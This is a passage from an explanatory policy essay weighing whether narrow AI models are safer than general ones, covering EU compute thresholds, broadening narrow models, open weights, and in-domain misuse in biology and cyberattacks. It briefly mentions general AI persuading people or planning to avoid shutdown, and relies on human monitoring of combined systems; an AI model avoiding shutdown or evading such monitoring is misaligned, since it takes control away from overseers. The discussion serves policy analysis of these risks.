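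The European Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That may be sensible for a model that is already broad, but if regulators applied a similar rule to narrow models, a company could broaden one considerably and stay far below the threshold.

A company could also broaden a system without any training by connecting a narrow model for chemistry or programming to a general model that understands people, much as DeepMind paired AlphaProof with Gemini. Aguirre accepts such combinations if people can monitor how the parts work together, but safety then depends on that monitoring rather than on gaps in any one model's knowledge.

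Once developers publish a model's weights, they no longer control whether others train the model further or connect it to other software, and they can't recall downloaded copies.

The claim that nobody could broaden a narrow model with few resources is therefore the weakest of the three. It holds up best for adding detailed factual knowledge through training, but the same facts are easy to supply in a prompt.

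### Danger within the domain

A model could stay narrow and still be dangerous. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, gives biology as the obvious example. An expert who wanted to make a biological weapon would need only a model that was very good at biology. The article makes the same point about large-scale cyberattacks. AI progress has been uneven so far, so the first systems to threaten whole societies might be far better than people in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest.

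This objection applies directly to a frontier-scale run on code or DNA, because all of the compute would go into a field where skill can do serious harm. A strong code-only model would probably be good at hacking even if its developer removed the material on attacks.

Defenders of narrow AI can reply that narrowness is mainly meant to prevent a different danger, people losing control of AI. Transformer agrees that this risk depends on general intelligence. A model that knows only biology can't persuade anyone or plan to avoid being shut down, so it does harm only if a person misuses it. Governments already have ways of dealing with dangerous tools. Tegmark proposes safety standards that become stricter as the potential for harm increases, just as governments regulate fentanyl more heavily than hammers. For the most dangerous research, such as work that could cause a pandemic, he would apply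 them to development as well as release. Aguirre similarly suggests stricter licensing for an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and passive.

Developers could also withhold the most dangerous part of a domain, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. This should work better when the danger lies in particular facts than when useful and harmful work require the same skill. For example, finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to repair the program or break into it.

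The reply is convincing as long as someone regulates narrow models according to the harm they could do. The European rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so a frontier-scale DNA model that excelled only at biology would probably be exempt.
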